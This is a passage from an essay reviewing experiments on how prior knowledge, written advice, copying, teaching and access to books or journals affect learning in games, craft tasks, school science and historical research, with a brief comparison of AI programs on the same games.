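Five minutes is very short compared with 115 hours, so the lack of a manual can't be the main reason the program learned so slowly. People who had read nothing about Frostbite still learned it hundreds of times faster than the program, probably in part because they already knew a lot about the world. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much such knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance until players could no longer use what they knew.

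Their game has platforms, ladders, spikes and an angry pink creature, and the player must fetch a key and reach a door. Players got no reward until they finished. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or goal, and 120 new people played each version.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
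| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these visual cues masked | about 20 | 40 |

With everything masked, people took about eleven times as long to finish. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many who finished said they had managed it only by memorising the game. These players could still count on things falling downwards and on the left key moving them left. The researchers had played an earlier version hundreds of times, but they struggled badly once they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys.

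To check whether the altered screens were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave similar alterations to a reinforcement learning program that gets extra reward for exploring. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the program. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to its performance. Making every platform look different nearly doubled the number of moves it needed, probably because its type of neural network is built to treat similar-looking things as similar. So people slowed down mostly because they could no longer use what they knew.

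In the smaller game, people finished in about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with the meaningful pictures replaced, while the program took about 4 million either way. Replacing the meaningful pictures roughly doubled the number of key presses people needed, but the program still needed about 600 times as many.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that two general assumptions, that anything that stands out is worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike, matter more than specific facts such as "ladders are for climbing". I would treat this ranking as tentative, because the slower versions of the game remove two kinds of knowledge at once. Plain blocks add 2.5 minutes, and hiding them among decoys adds another 3.4. Textured backgrounds add 2.9 minutes, and making every platform different adds another 2.9.

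These results can be reconciled with the Frostbite experiment, where blurring the animals made no significant difference, because Tsividis and colleagues changed much less. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams, but left the water, ice floes and igloo easy to recognise. Players could still see where every animal was and which ones looked alike, so they could still use the general assumptions that Dubey and colleagues found so valuable. The blurred Frostbite should therefore be compared with the plain-block version, which took 4.3 minutes, not the 20-minute version.

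That still leaves a gap between no effect in Frostbite and a doubling of the time in the platform game. One reason is that knowing about animals helps little in Frostbite, where birds can push a person over as real birds can't. Knowing about keys and doors helped a lot in the platform game, where nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When the objects were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Frostbite also awards points throughout, so players quickly learn what is good for them, whereas the platform game gave no reward until the end.

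The Frostbite result is also uncertain. Based on the published intervals, the true effect of blurring could be anywhere from a loss of about 215 points, or 60% of the unaided score, to a gain of about 337. The experiment was too noisy to detect a moderate effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that blurring had no effect.

People acquire some of this prior knowledge without books. According to the developmental research that Dubey and colleagues review, babies have a basic notion of objects at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. But keys, doors and ladders are human inventions, and people learn about them largely from other people, so the "no help" players, like the baker, had already had some help.

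Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers put a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 players assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Ten chains of players with two lives each

The Frostbite manual was complete and correct from the start, but most knowledge begins as the incomplete and partly mistaken notes of someone who has just failed. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, tested whether knowledge can accumulate through such notes.

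Eighty people took part in ten transmission chains of eight. Each person played ten games in which coloured blocks stood for everything, so players had to find out, for example, that the yellow block was deadly. Each game had four to six levels, and a player had only two lives. Afterwards the player wrote a message for the next person in the chain, starting from the one they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next person did.

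The first generation of players won almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation won about 1.5 more on average than the one before, so the eighth won 10 to 11 more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key presses to win a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and players who had done well rewrote more of the message. Early players admitted ignorance more often in their messages, while later players added more general strategy, such as avoiding getting trapped.

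The researchers compared the chains with solo players from the 2021 study that scored people and programs across 90 games. The solo players had played the same games with unlimited lives, and the researchers counted every two of those lives as one "generation". In most games, the average chain and the average solo player reached the same highest level after roughly the same number of lives.

With two lives and a few sentences of advice, the eighth player in a chain did about as well as a solo player on their fifteenth and sixteenth lives. If anything, the chains were at a disadvantage, because every new player started again at level one, while solo players continued from the level they had reached. But a chain drew on eight people, and one good player could improve the message for everybody after them. The solo players also came from a different recruitment site and had no limit on their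 lives, which may have made them more reckless.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.87 between chains and solo players in how quickly they learned each game, so games that were hard for chains tended to be hard for solo players too. The evidence that the two did equally well is that they reached similar levels after a similar number of lives. The correlation doesn't show this, because it would have been 1 even if chains had learned exactly half as much as solo players in every game.

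The experiment shows that people can pass on partial knowledge in writing without losing it, which is one requirement for cumulative culture. It doesn't show cumulative culture itself, because the chains only matched a long-lived individual, and solo players with enough lives worked out the same things alone. The games couldn't have shown more, since a chain that reaches the last level can't improve any further. Outside the laboratory, matching a long-lived individual can still take a chain beyond what any real person could learn alone. If a craft takes 300 years of trial and error, a chain that keeps pace with an imaginary 300-year-old will surpass everyone who has only one lifetime to learn it.

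In some chains, a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, and the next player finished the game again. The player who failed had usually left most of the message unchanged, so the next player could still learn from someone better. A written message therefore avoids the loss that Henrich expects when each learner has only one person to copy. Tessler and colleagues note that an editable document is an especially rich way of passing on knowledge, and they didn't test whether chains would do as well with demonstrations or with messages written from scratch each time.

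### Combining advice with experience

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested advice and practice in the same experiment. They split 120 players into three groups of 40. One group received no advice, another received a message from an earlier player, and the third received a message written by the researchers' computer model. Each person played five of ten coloured-block games, with 15 lives to complete four levels. The analysis covers only the first ten lives.

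Advice from a human player cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25, a reduction of 44%. That is a large effect for one paragraph by a stranger who had first played the game that day. But in nine of the ten games, the median player finished within ten lives without advice, so advice could save only a few attempts.

The exception was avoidGeorge, which demands quick planning to protect friendly blocks from an attacker. The median player without advice finished none of its four levels. Many people also got stuck in relational, in which players make new kinds of block by pushing others together. Without advice, 40% of people failed to solve even two of its four levels, and only a quarter tested the combinations systematically. This was one of the games in which advice helped most. Players who had read about making blocks found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Across four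 games with dangers to avoid, players with a relevant warning died 37% to 67% less often. (These ranges cover both people and the computer model.)

Advice did little for people in aliens, missileCommand and plaqueAttack, which depend on quick reactions. A player can know exactly what to shoot and still miss. The baker has a similar problem with kneading.

To explain how people might combine the two sources, Colas and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

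P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, meaning a full set of rules. P(T) is how plausible that theory was beforehand. P(E | T) is how likely the player's experience would be if the theory were true, and P(L | T) is how likely someone who believed the theory would be to write the message. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the products for all the theories must be rescaled to add up to 100%.

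As an example with invented numbers, suppose yellow blocks are either deadly or harmless, and you start out 10% sure that they are deadly. Then you die while touching a yellow block and an orange block at the same time. You were certain to die if yellow is deadly, and had a 30% chance of dying if it is harmless, since orange might be deadly. You also have a message from another player warning you to avoid yellow. Half of all players who thought yellow was deadly would write that, as would 5% of those who thought it was harmless, perhaps because they mixed up the colours.

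| Evidence | Yellow kills | Yellow is harmless | Belief that yellow kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| The death | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 27% |
| The message | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 53% |
| Both | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0135 | 79% |

The rule lets us compare evidence from reading with evidence from experience. The message multiplies the odds that yellow kills by 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05), and the death multiplies them by 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3). Two such deaths would multiply the odds by 11, so the message provides slightly less evidence than two deaths. A vaguer message, or one from somebody less reliable, would provide less.

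Bad advice can do harm by keeping players from finding out that it is wrong. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. If a message wrongly warns that yellow kills, touching yellow once and surviving would reduce that belief to zero, but a player who believes the warning won't touch yellow. In avoidGeorge, one message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person who read it avoided green for the first three attempts, as did the computer model, while other players touched green five times on average. This example involves only one message and one reader, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

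The computer model can't check every theory, because there are more than 10²⁰ of them even for a game with five kinds of object. It keeps 20 candidates, changes one rule at a time, and favours changes that fit the evidence better. To estimate P(E | T), it replays its own moves in a simulation of each theory. To estimate P(L | T), it uses a language model to judge how likely a player who believed the theory would be to write the exact message. It then plans its moves using the best theory it has.

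With human advice, the model's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Messages that helped people also tended to help the model, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.24, so the model is a weak guide to which messages will help people. The model also had a big advantage over people, because the researchers gave it the complete vocabulary of possible rules, while a person has to consider that the blocks might do anything.

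### How programs did on the same games

Colas and colleagues also tested programs without that vocabulary. A DDQN failed to finish a single level of any game within ten lives. When given 2,000 attempts at each game, it solved aliens within the first 50, because it earned a point for every alien it shot, and solved three other simple games later. It mostly made no progress in games that gave few rewards along the way. A program that knew the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life. So for a program that can plan and aim well, almost all the difficulty of these games is in finding out the rules, which a message can convey.

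They also tried a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with a scratchpad for its notes. It had been trained on far more text than any of the human players had read, but it never got past the first level, and in seven of the ten games it didn't get that far. Human advice made no significant difference. The model had trouble inferring rules from its observations, making plans and carrying them out. Training on general text evidently did not substitute for the ability to learn from a game in progress.

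That result is now out of date. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models that write out their reasoning before each move, and let them look back over everything that had happened in the game. On the same kind of coloured-block game, the best model solved 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people and 28% for a DDQN. The models also needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while the DDQN needed far more.

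The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people had 60 seconds per level and the models had a limited number of moves. The models' instructions also described how such games generally work and gave hints on discovering the rules. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much the models had already learned about games from their training text, though people had played games before too. With those caveats, reading now seems to give a program something like the general knowledge that a person brings to a new game, which the DDQN lacked.

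It is unclear how far this extends. *AI GameStore* (2026) reports a much larger gap between models and people on 100 games designed for people. In most of the games where models made any progress, their scores were 10% to 30% of the median person's. They did worst at remembering, planning and learning how the game worked.

Language models are also weak at learning from repeated play. Once people in the study by Botos and colleagues had won a level, they took a median of 32 steps to win it again. The language models took 45 to 88, largely because some of them replayed their first winning route, detours included, even when their reasoning had included a shorter one. Larger models may do this less. The replaying declined with size in one of the two model families tested and was almost absent in the other. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model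 agents play three strategy games repeatedly. People moved fairly steadily from taking immediate gains to planning ahead, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often didn't last.

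## Experiments on copying, teaching and discovery

Players of the coloured-block games could state most of what they had learned in a sentence, such as a warning about yellow blocks. Craft knowledge is often harder to write down, and a learner may have to pick it up by studying a finished object or watching somebody work. Psychologists have therefore also run transmission chains in which people make things.

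### Paper aeroplanes and equal time

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, set up ten chains of ten people. Each person watched earlier builders for five minutes and then had five minutes to fold a sheet of A4 into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Participants could talk to each other, and finished planes stayed on display with their flight distances written beside them.

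The first builders' planes flew 2.3 metres on average, and the tenth builders' flew 7.1 metres. In another ten chains, towers of spaghetti and modelling clay rose from 34 cm to 53 cm. Raters found planes from the same chain more alike than planes from different chains, as expected if people were copying. Planes from different chains also became more alike over time, probably because builders in different chains were arriving at the same good designs.

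Paper planes are an easy case for copying. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* objects that most people have made one before, and that a builder can copy the fold marks without teaching. Caldwell and Millen also did not test anyone folding ten planes alone, so their results don't show whether a chain of people does better than one person with ten attempts.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, added a comparison with people working alone, in an experiment with 543 students. In chains where each person saw one earlier plane, the average flight distance grew by 1.21 metres over eight generations. People who folded eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres. Fay and colleagues advise caution because each lone builder had eight times as much practice as a member of a chain. Still, the result resembles that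 of Tessler's message chains, which did about as well as one person with the same total number of lives.

Fay and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether larger populations improve faster, as Henrich's equation predicts. They found the opposite. Chains in which each person saw two or four earlier planes didn't reliably improve, even though the best of those planes was better to begin with. People had to look at every plane, good or bad, and the more they saw, the less closely they copied. Henrich assumes that learners pick out and copy the best example, but four planes in quick succession may be too much to remember for people to do that.

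Lone learners did even better in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024). Players in a computer game combined materials into tools and used the tools to make totem poles. Some played in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and inherited a record of every recipe their chain had discovered so far. Others played alone for 25 minutes on each of four days and kept their own record from day to day. After 100 minutes in total, the lone players were well ahead of the chains.

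The chains lost skill, not recipes, which the computer passed on automatically. Players had to rebuild the inherited tools before they could invent anything new. In the fourth session, this took lone players 3.2 minutes and chain members 8.7 minutes, even though the lone players had more to rebuild. For the chains, rebuilding took up 20% of the session after one generation and 35% after three. Derex and colleagues point to models in which this share keeps growing until people spend all their time learning what is already known.

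Boyd draws a more favourable conclusion from an earlier experiment with totem poles. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he says that the more complicated the task, the more cumulative culture beats individual learning. But lone players in that experiment had only as much time as each member of a group, not the group's combined time. Both results can be right, because people achieve more in a given time if they can use other people's discoveries, and would achieve more still if they could also have everyone else's practice.

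This only partly supports the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis. Later members of a chain did better than a beginner given the same time, but no better than a lone learner given as much time as the whole chain. Derex and colleagues think that no experiment can test whether culture surpasses what one isolated person could achieve in a lifetime.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

It is harder to work out how a stone flake was made by looking at it than to see where a paper plane was folded. Early toolmakers made flakes by striking a stone core with a hammerstone, and success depended on the edge they chose and its angle. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015), Morgan and colleagues had 184 adults learn this skill in chains. Some chains had only finished flakes to study, and others watched a toolmaker at work. A third set had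 a teacher who could slow down or adjust the learner's grip but couldn't gesture or speak. A fourth set could use gestures, and a fifth could use both gestures and speech.

Watching alone brought no clear improvement over studying the flakes, but teaching did, especially when it included speech. ZME Science reports that gestures doubled the chance that a blow would produce a usable flake, and speech quadrupled it.

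*Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* seems to contradict this, because people in its experiments who were taught only by voice did almost as badly as people with no training. But the teachers who spoke in Morgan's study could also point and demonstrate. Advice to strike nearer the edge is much more useful when the teacher is pointing to the right spot. If that explains the difference, a written manual for making stone tools might help a beginner very little, though neither study tested one.

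### The wheel experiment

People can copy a paper plane or a stone flake without knowing why it works. The cultural and cognitive niche views differ on whether good designs can accumulate without that understanding. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this in Lille with a wheel that rolled down a pair of sloping rails.

The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight of about 100 grams that could sit in any of 12 positions. That allows 12⁴, or 20,736, different wheels. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then moved the weights and released the wheel. A timer measured how long the wheel took to roll about a metre.

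Its speed depends partly on its moment of inertia, which is how strongly it resists being spun. For weights of mass m at distances d₁ to d₄ from the axle, their contribution is:

m(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)

Because the distances are squared, a weight in the outermost position, 37.3 cm from the axle, adds about 33 times as much inertia as one in the innermost, at 6.5 cm. Moving all the weights inwards therefore makes a faster wheel. But the wheel also starts better if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side, because the extra weight on that side helps to turn it. This requires moving at least one weight outwards, which increases the inertia. The fastest wheels have either the top weight or the top and right-hand weights further out than the rest.

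The researchers recruited students for 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned money for their own speeds and for the next person's. Afterwards they looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel would be faster, or whether the speeds would be the same. Half the pairs tested inertia and half tested the centre of mass.

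| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Average speed, metres per hour** | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| **Average test score out of 10** | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so four handovers closed more than 70% of the gap to that speed. Scores on the test didn't rise, so the fifth student apparently understood the wheel no better than the first, despite having a much better one.

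Even the first students understood something, since they scored above the 3.3 that guessing among three answers would give on average. Nor did they choose wheels at random. They tended to balance the weights or to put the centre of mass towards the upper right, where it helps, and the researchers accept that this sped up the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve without understanding improving too, but weak evidence that people could improve a design with no understanding at all.

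In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short theory that completed the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Their wheels improved no faster than those in the chains without theories. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Another 32 received a theory that covered only one of the two, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

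The half-true theories changed what people tried. People told about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They then did better on the questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. People told about the centre of mass showed the reverse pattern. Students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, which suggests that the theories limited people's understanding by narrowing their experiments.

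### Does technical reasoning drive the improvement?

Unlike the Lille team, Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon hold that people improve technology mainly through technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by one of the group, describes the flaw they saw in the test. "No difference" was never the right answer, but people who expected all three answers to come up equally often would choose it about a third of the time.

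The objection has some merit. If a student could rank every pair correctly but felt obliged to answer "no difference" a third of the time, she would score 6.7 instead of 10. A guesser would still score 3.3, so the range between complete ignorance and complete understanding would shrink from 6.7 points to 3.3, and any gain would look half as large. The Lille results are consistent with a rise of up to about one point over the four handovers, which is nearly a third of the smaller range. A moderate gain in understanding could therefore have gone unnoticed.

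Osiurak and colleagues rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. People who had used the wheel also understood it better than a control group who had never used it.

It is still unclear whether better reasoning produced faster wheels or inheriting a faster wheel taught people what makes wheels fast. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gives stronger evidence because participants received only partial or degraded information from the previous person. Blind copying should work poorly under those conditions, but the wheels and people's understanding both improved, and the designs converged. People must have filled in what was missing, presumably by reasoning, though trial and error could also have led them to similar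 designs.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They had everyone write a theory for the next person, and scored the theories as well as the test. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores were related to neither theory quality nor wheel speed. They conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

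Their theory scores are also hard to interpret, because people inherited the previous person's theory and could pass on a good one by copying it, just as they could copy a good wheel. Speeds and theories both improved along the chains, so they would have been correlated even if neither affected the other.

Changing the task would test understanding better. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may succeed until the materials or the environment change. An experimenter could make one of the four weights much heavier after the fifth person and see who adapts. Someone who understood inertia would move that weight inwards at once, whereas a copier would have to experiment again.

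So far, the evidence supports the Lille team's claim that a chain can improve a design faster than it improves anyone's understanding. The Lyon results make it doubtful that understanding usually stays flat, but neither side has shown how much of the wheels' extra speed came from reasoning. In all three versions of the experiment, people also had five attempts of their own, which the chains needed to find better wheels rather than just pass on good ones.

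### Discovery and instruction in school

The students in Lille could have learned more by changing one weight at a time. Designing a fair test like this is a standard part of school science, and psychologists have used this skill to compare direct instruction with discovery.

Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, gave 112 eight- to ten-year-olds a pair of ramps. The children could vary the slope, the surface, the starting point and the type of ball, and had to find out what made a ball roll further. A teacher showed one group good and bad comparisons and explained why only some were fair. The other group used the same ramps but got no explanations or feedback from a teacher.

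Eight children could already design fair tests. Among the rest, 40 of the 52 who were taught the method learned it, compared with 12 of the 52 who had to discover it themselves. When the children criticised other pupils' science posters a week later, those who had mastered fair tests did about equally well whether they had been taught the method or discovered it. This counts against the idea that children understand a method more deeply if they discover it. The 12 discoverers were probably among the ablest in their group, which should have given them an advantage over the 40 taught children. But 12 is a small number, and judging posters is only one measure of understanding.

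Discovery was especially hard here because the ramp gives children no feedback on whether their comparison was fair. If a child changes the slope and the ball together, one ball still rolls further than the other. In the wheel experiment, by contrast, a bad design was visibly slow.

*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies. It reported differences in units of standard deviation and treated unaided discovery separately from discovery with help, such as feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain one's reasoning.

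| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided discovery against explicit instruction | 580 | −0.38 | −0.44 to −0.31 |
| Guided discovery against other instruction | 360 | +0.30 | +0.23 to +0.36 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil left to discover things unaided would do better than about 35% of pupils given explicit instruction. The average pupil with guided discovery would do better than about 62% of those taught in other ways. These differences are modest, and they come from two separate comparisons. "Other instruction" covers several kinds of teaching, so guided discovery doesn't necessarily beat a good explicit lesson by 0.30 standard deviations. Many of the comparisons also came from the same studies, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate studies would.

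Even so, the change of sign suggests that pupils benefit from working things out when somebody else has narrowed the problem and tells them how they are doing. Their position is then like that of a player with a good message, or a student who inherits two decent wheels and has five attempts to improve them.

### How teaching can narrow exploration

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found a drawback to instruction in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*. They gave preschool children a toy that could do several things, including squeak. For some children, an adult who clearly knew the toy said she would show them how it worked, then made it squeak. Others saw the same demonstration cut short, saw an adult find the squeak by accident, or saw no demonstration.

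The taught children focused almost entirely on the squeaker, while the others explored more widely and were more likely to find the toy's other functions. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing one given to an adult.

Bonawitz and colleagues consider this a reasonable inference. A teacher who knows a toy well would normally show everything interesting about it, so if she stops after the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to find. As an invented example, suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does more than squeak. A teacher would certainly stop after the squeak if that were all, but would stop there only 20% of the time if the toy did more. The child's estimate should then fall to:

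(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

An interruption would have stopped the teacher in either case, so the child learns nothing from it and the estimate stays at 50%. The inference goes wrong only when the teacher leaves out something useful or doesn't know about it. Unfortunately, that is the situation at the edge of what people know. The inherited wheel theories did similar harm because they were true but incomplete, and they discouraged people from looking further.

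Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, also qualified the advantage of instruction by following children for longer. Some fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) had a single lesson on fair tests, some practised on suitable problems in 12 sessions over about ten weeks, and some did both. The lesson alone wasn't enough for lasting skill, and children who practised could acquire the skill without it. Klahr and Nigam's result may therefore be mostly about how quickly children learn. Dean and Kuhn's children also had carefully chosen problems to practise on, which gave them much more help than working with a ramp and getting no feedback.

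### When to copy and when to experiment

Inherited knowledge usually brings quick gains in these experiments, and people's own trials then extend it or expose its mistakes. The best mix of the two seems to depend partly on how easy the task is to describe or to see. Copying a finished object is enough for paper planes and rice baskets but not for stone tools, according to *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, a paper on toolmaking by crows. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes people learning simple knots by looking or imitating but needing direct teaching for complex ones.

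Planes and flakes differ in many ways besides how easy they are to copy. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* avoids this problem by varying how much information players saw within one game. Players who saw the full recipe for an item could easily reproduce it, while those who saw only part had to work out the rest. The amount of information shown strongly affected how much knowledge accumulated.

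The harm done by mistakes should matter too, but these experiments hardly tested it. A failed attempt wasted only a sheet of paper in the plane task and a minute in the wheel task. Experimenting works better when mistakes do little harm, so the lone learners in these studies probably did better than they would have done with manioc or Arctic clothing. A learner who can't risk many failures should rely more on what others know, provided it is reliable. The snerdwump arithmetic supports this, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the consequences of failure.

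The tasks were also short, which makes it hard to compare what a person can work out alone with what a culture can pass on. Most lasted less than an hour and had a solution that one person could reach or approach alone, so inherited knowledge could save time but had little chance to get people further than they could get by themselves. The participants were mainly Western students who could read and had learned some physics. Högberg and colleagues add that people operated the wheel through a computer, and that some didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A hunter learning to make a bow, by contrast, handles the materials for years and depends on the bow for food.

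The experiments probably understate what culture can add over many generations, because the chains were so short, and overstate what a person can do alone, because participants already had knowledge learned from others. These problems least affect the finding that a true but incomplete lesson can stop people from looking further, since people in a longer chain or with more education could inherit such a lesson just as easily.

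## What happened when access to books, journals or the internet changed

An hour-long laboratory experiment is too short to show how years of reading affect a career. Economists have instead studied cases where wars, philanthropists or governments changed what thousands of people could read, and have traced the effects over the following decades.

Researchers can't measure the effect of access by comparing people who read a lot with people who don't, because able people seek out books. According to a VoxEU column on early twentieth-century science, researchers who cited the best work also wrote more influential papers, but they may just have belonged to networks of very productive scientists who cited each other. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a change in access that had nothing to do with the readers' ability. Suppose two groups of scientists each publish 10 papers a year.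 A war then cuts the first group off from its journals, and its output falls to 6 papers while the second group's falls to 9. The second group kept its journals and still published one paper fewer, so the estimated effect of losing the journals is the other three. Lasting differences in talent don't affect the estimate, because it uses only changes in output. It assumes that both groups' output would have changed equally if both had kept their journals. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate's accuracy depends on choosing a good comparison group.

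### Scientists without the latest journals

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from the stamps that librarians put on each issue as it arrived. The delay for the British journal *Nature*, from an allied country, went from 10 days to 27 during the war. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, so the two sides had little contact for more than a decade.

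The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to work from the scientists' own country. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than that they were refusing to credit the enemy.

Some fields had relied on research from enemy countries much more than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Based on data for 8,734 scientists in many fields and countries, Iaria and colleagues estimate that a difference like this reduced each biochemist's output by about 0.15 papers a year after 1914, or a third. Italian physicists had relied on enemy research even more, and lost an estimated 55% of their output relative to a field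 that had relied only on frontier research from home. The affected scientists also produced less of the research that led to Nobel Prize nominations.

Scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. Part of this gap arises because the average scientist published only about one paper every four years in these journals and so had few to lose. The proportional gap must be smaller, but it is in the same direction as in the baker's table, where books add more for someone who also practises.

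War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested whether these explained the loss. The loss remains when they compare scientists in the same broad field and on the same side of the war, and when they leave out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. It also remains when they count only papers in journals from the scientists' own side, which didn't need an enemy editor's approval. They also matched the scientists to more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that those who had relied on foreign work were dying at a higher rate.

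The main weakness of this evidence is that international meetings nearly stopped at the same time as the journals. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Germany sent 70 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1912 and none to those of 1920 and 1924. Scientists therefore lost papers and also visits and conversations, through which they would have picked up some tacit knowledge from each other. A delay in receiving journals might have done less harm on its own.

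By 1927 the journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war, so it is also a little odd that the worst-affected scientists still hadn't caught up by 1930. Perhaps a lost decade put them permanently behind, or something else had changed in their fields. Still, a loss of about a third is hard to reconcile with the individual-learner hypothesis, which predicts that losing journals does researchers little harm.

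### German science books at lower prices

The Second World War made some foreign science easier to get. In 1942 the US government took over German-owned copyrights. It issued six-month licences that let American publishers print exact copies of German science books, according to a Cato Institute research brief. The average price fell by 25% as a result, according to the American Economic Association.

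Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used this to study how cheaper access affected research. They tracked English-language citations to 283 German chemistry and mathematics books from 1920 to 1970, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). They compared these with citations to Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights the government had not confiscated, and compared English-language citations to a reprinted book with other-language citations to the same book. Both comparisons showed an increase in English-language citations to the reprinted books. In a 2018 version of the study, Biasi and Moser reported that each 10% fall in a book's price was associated with 43% more citations.

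I trust the increase more than the 43% figure, because publishers chose the prices and may have cut them most for books they expected to sell well. A citation also shows only that somebody used a book. A chemist who could now afford a German handbook might have cited it instead of an American one without doing better chemistry. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because citations rose most in places whose libraries acquired the reprints, and Biasi and Moser also found increases in new PhDs and in patents that drew on the books.

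Much of the benefit of the reprints went to scientists at poorer institutions, whereas the most productive scientists lost the most in the First World War. These results are compatible because a lower price changes little for a professor whose library already owns the book, while a blockade cuts off rich and poor libraries alike. Everyone who gained from the reprints already had enough training to follow a German chemistry text.

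### Inventors near a library

Before the internet, an American inventor who wanted to search the full record of patents had to visit the Patent Office near Washington or a patent library. In 1975 there were only 20 patent libraries, mostly in the north-east and Midwest. The Patent Office then set out to open at least one in every state, and had done so by 1997. Each new patent library was an existing library that made room for the documents and trained staff to help people search them.

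Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared patenting around new patent libraries with patenting around other libraries in the same state that held federal laws and government papers. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, patenting rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison areas. Their preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 residents. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, which is about the longest distance people would commute to read a patent.

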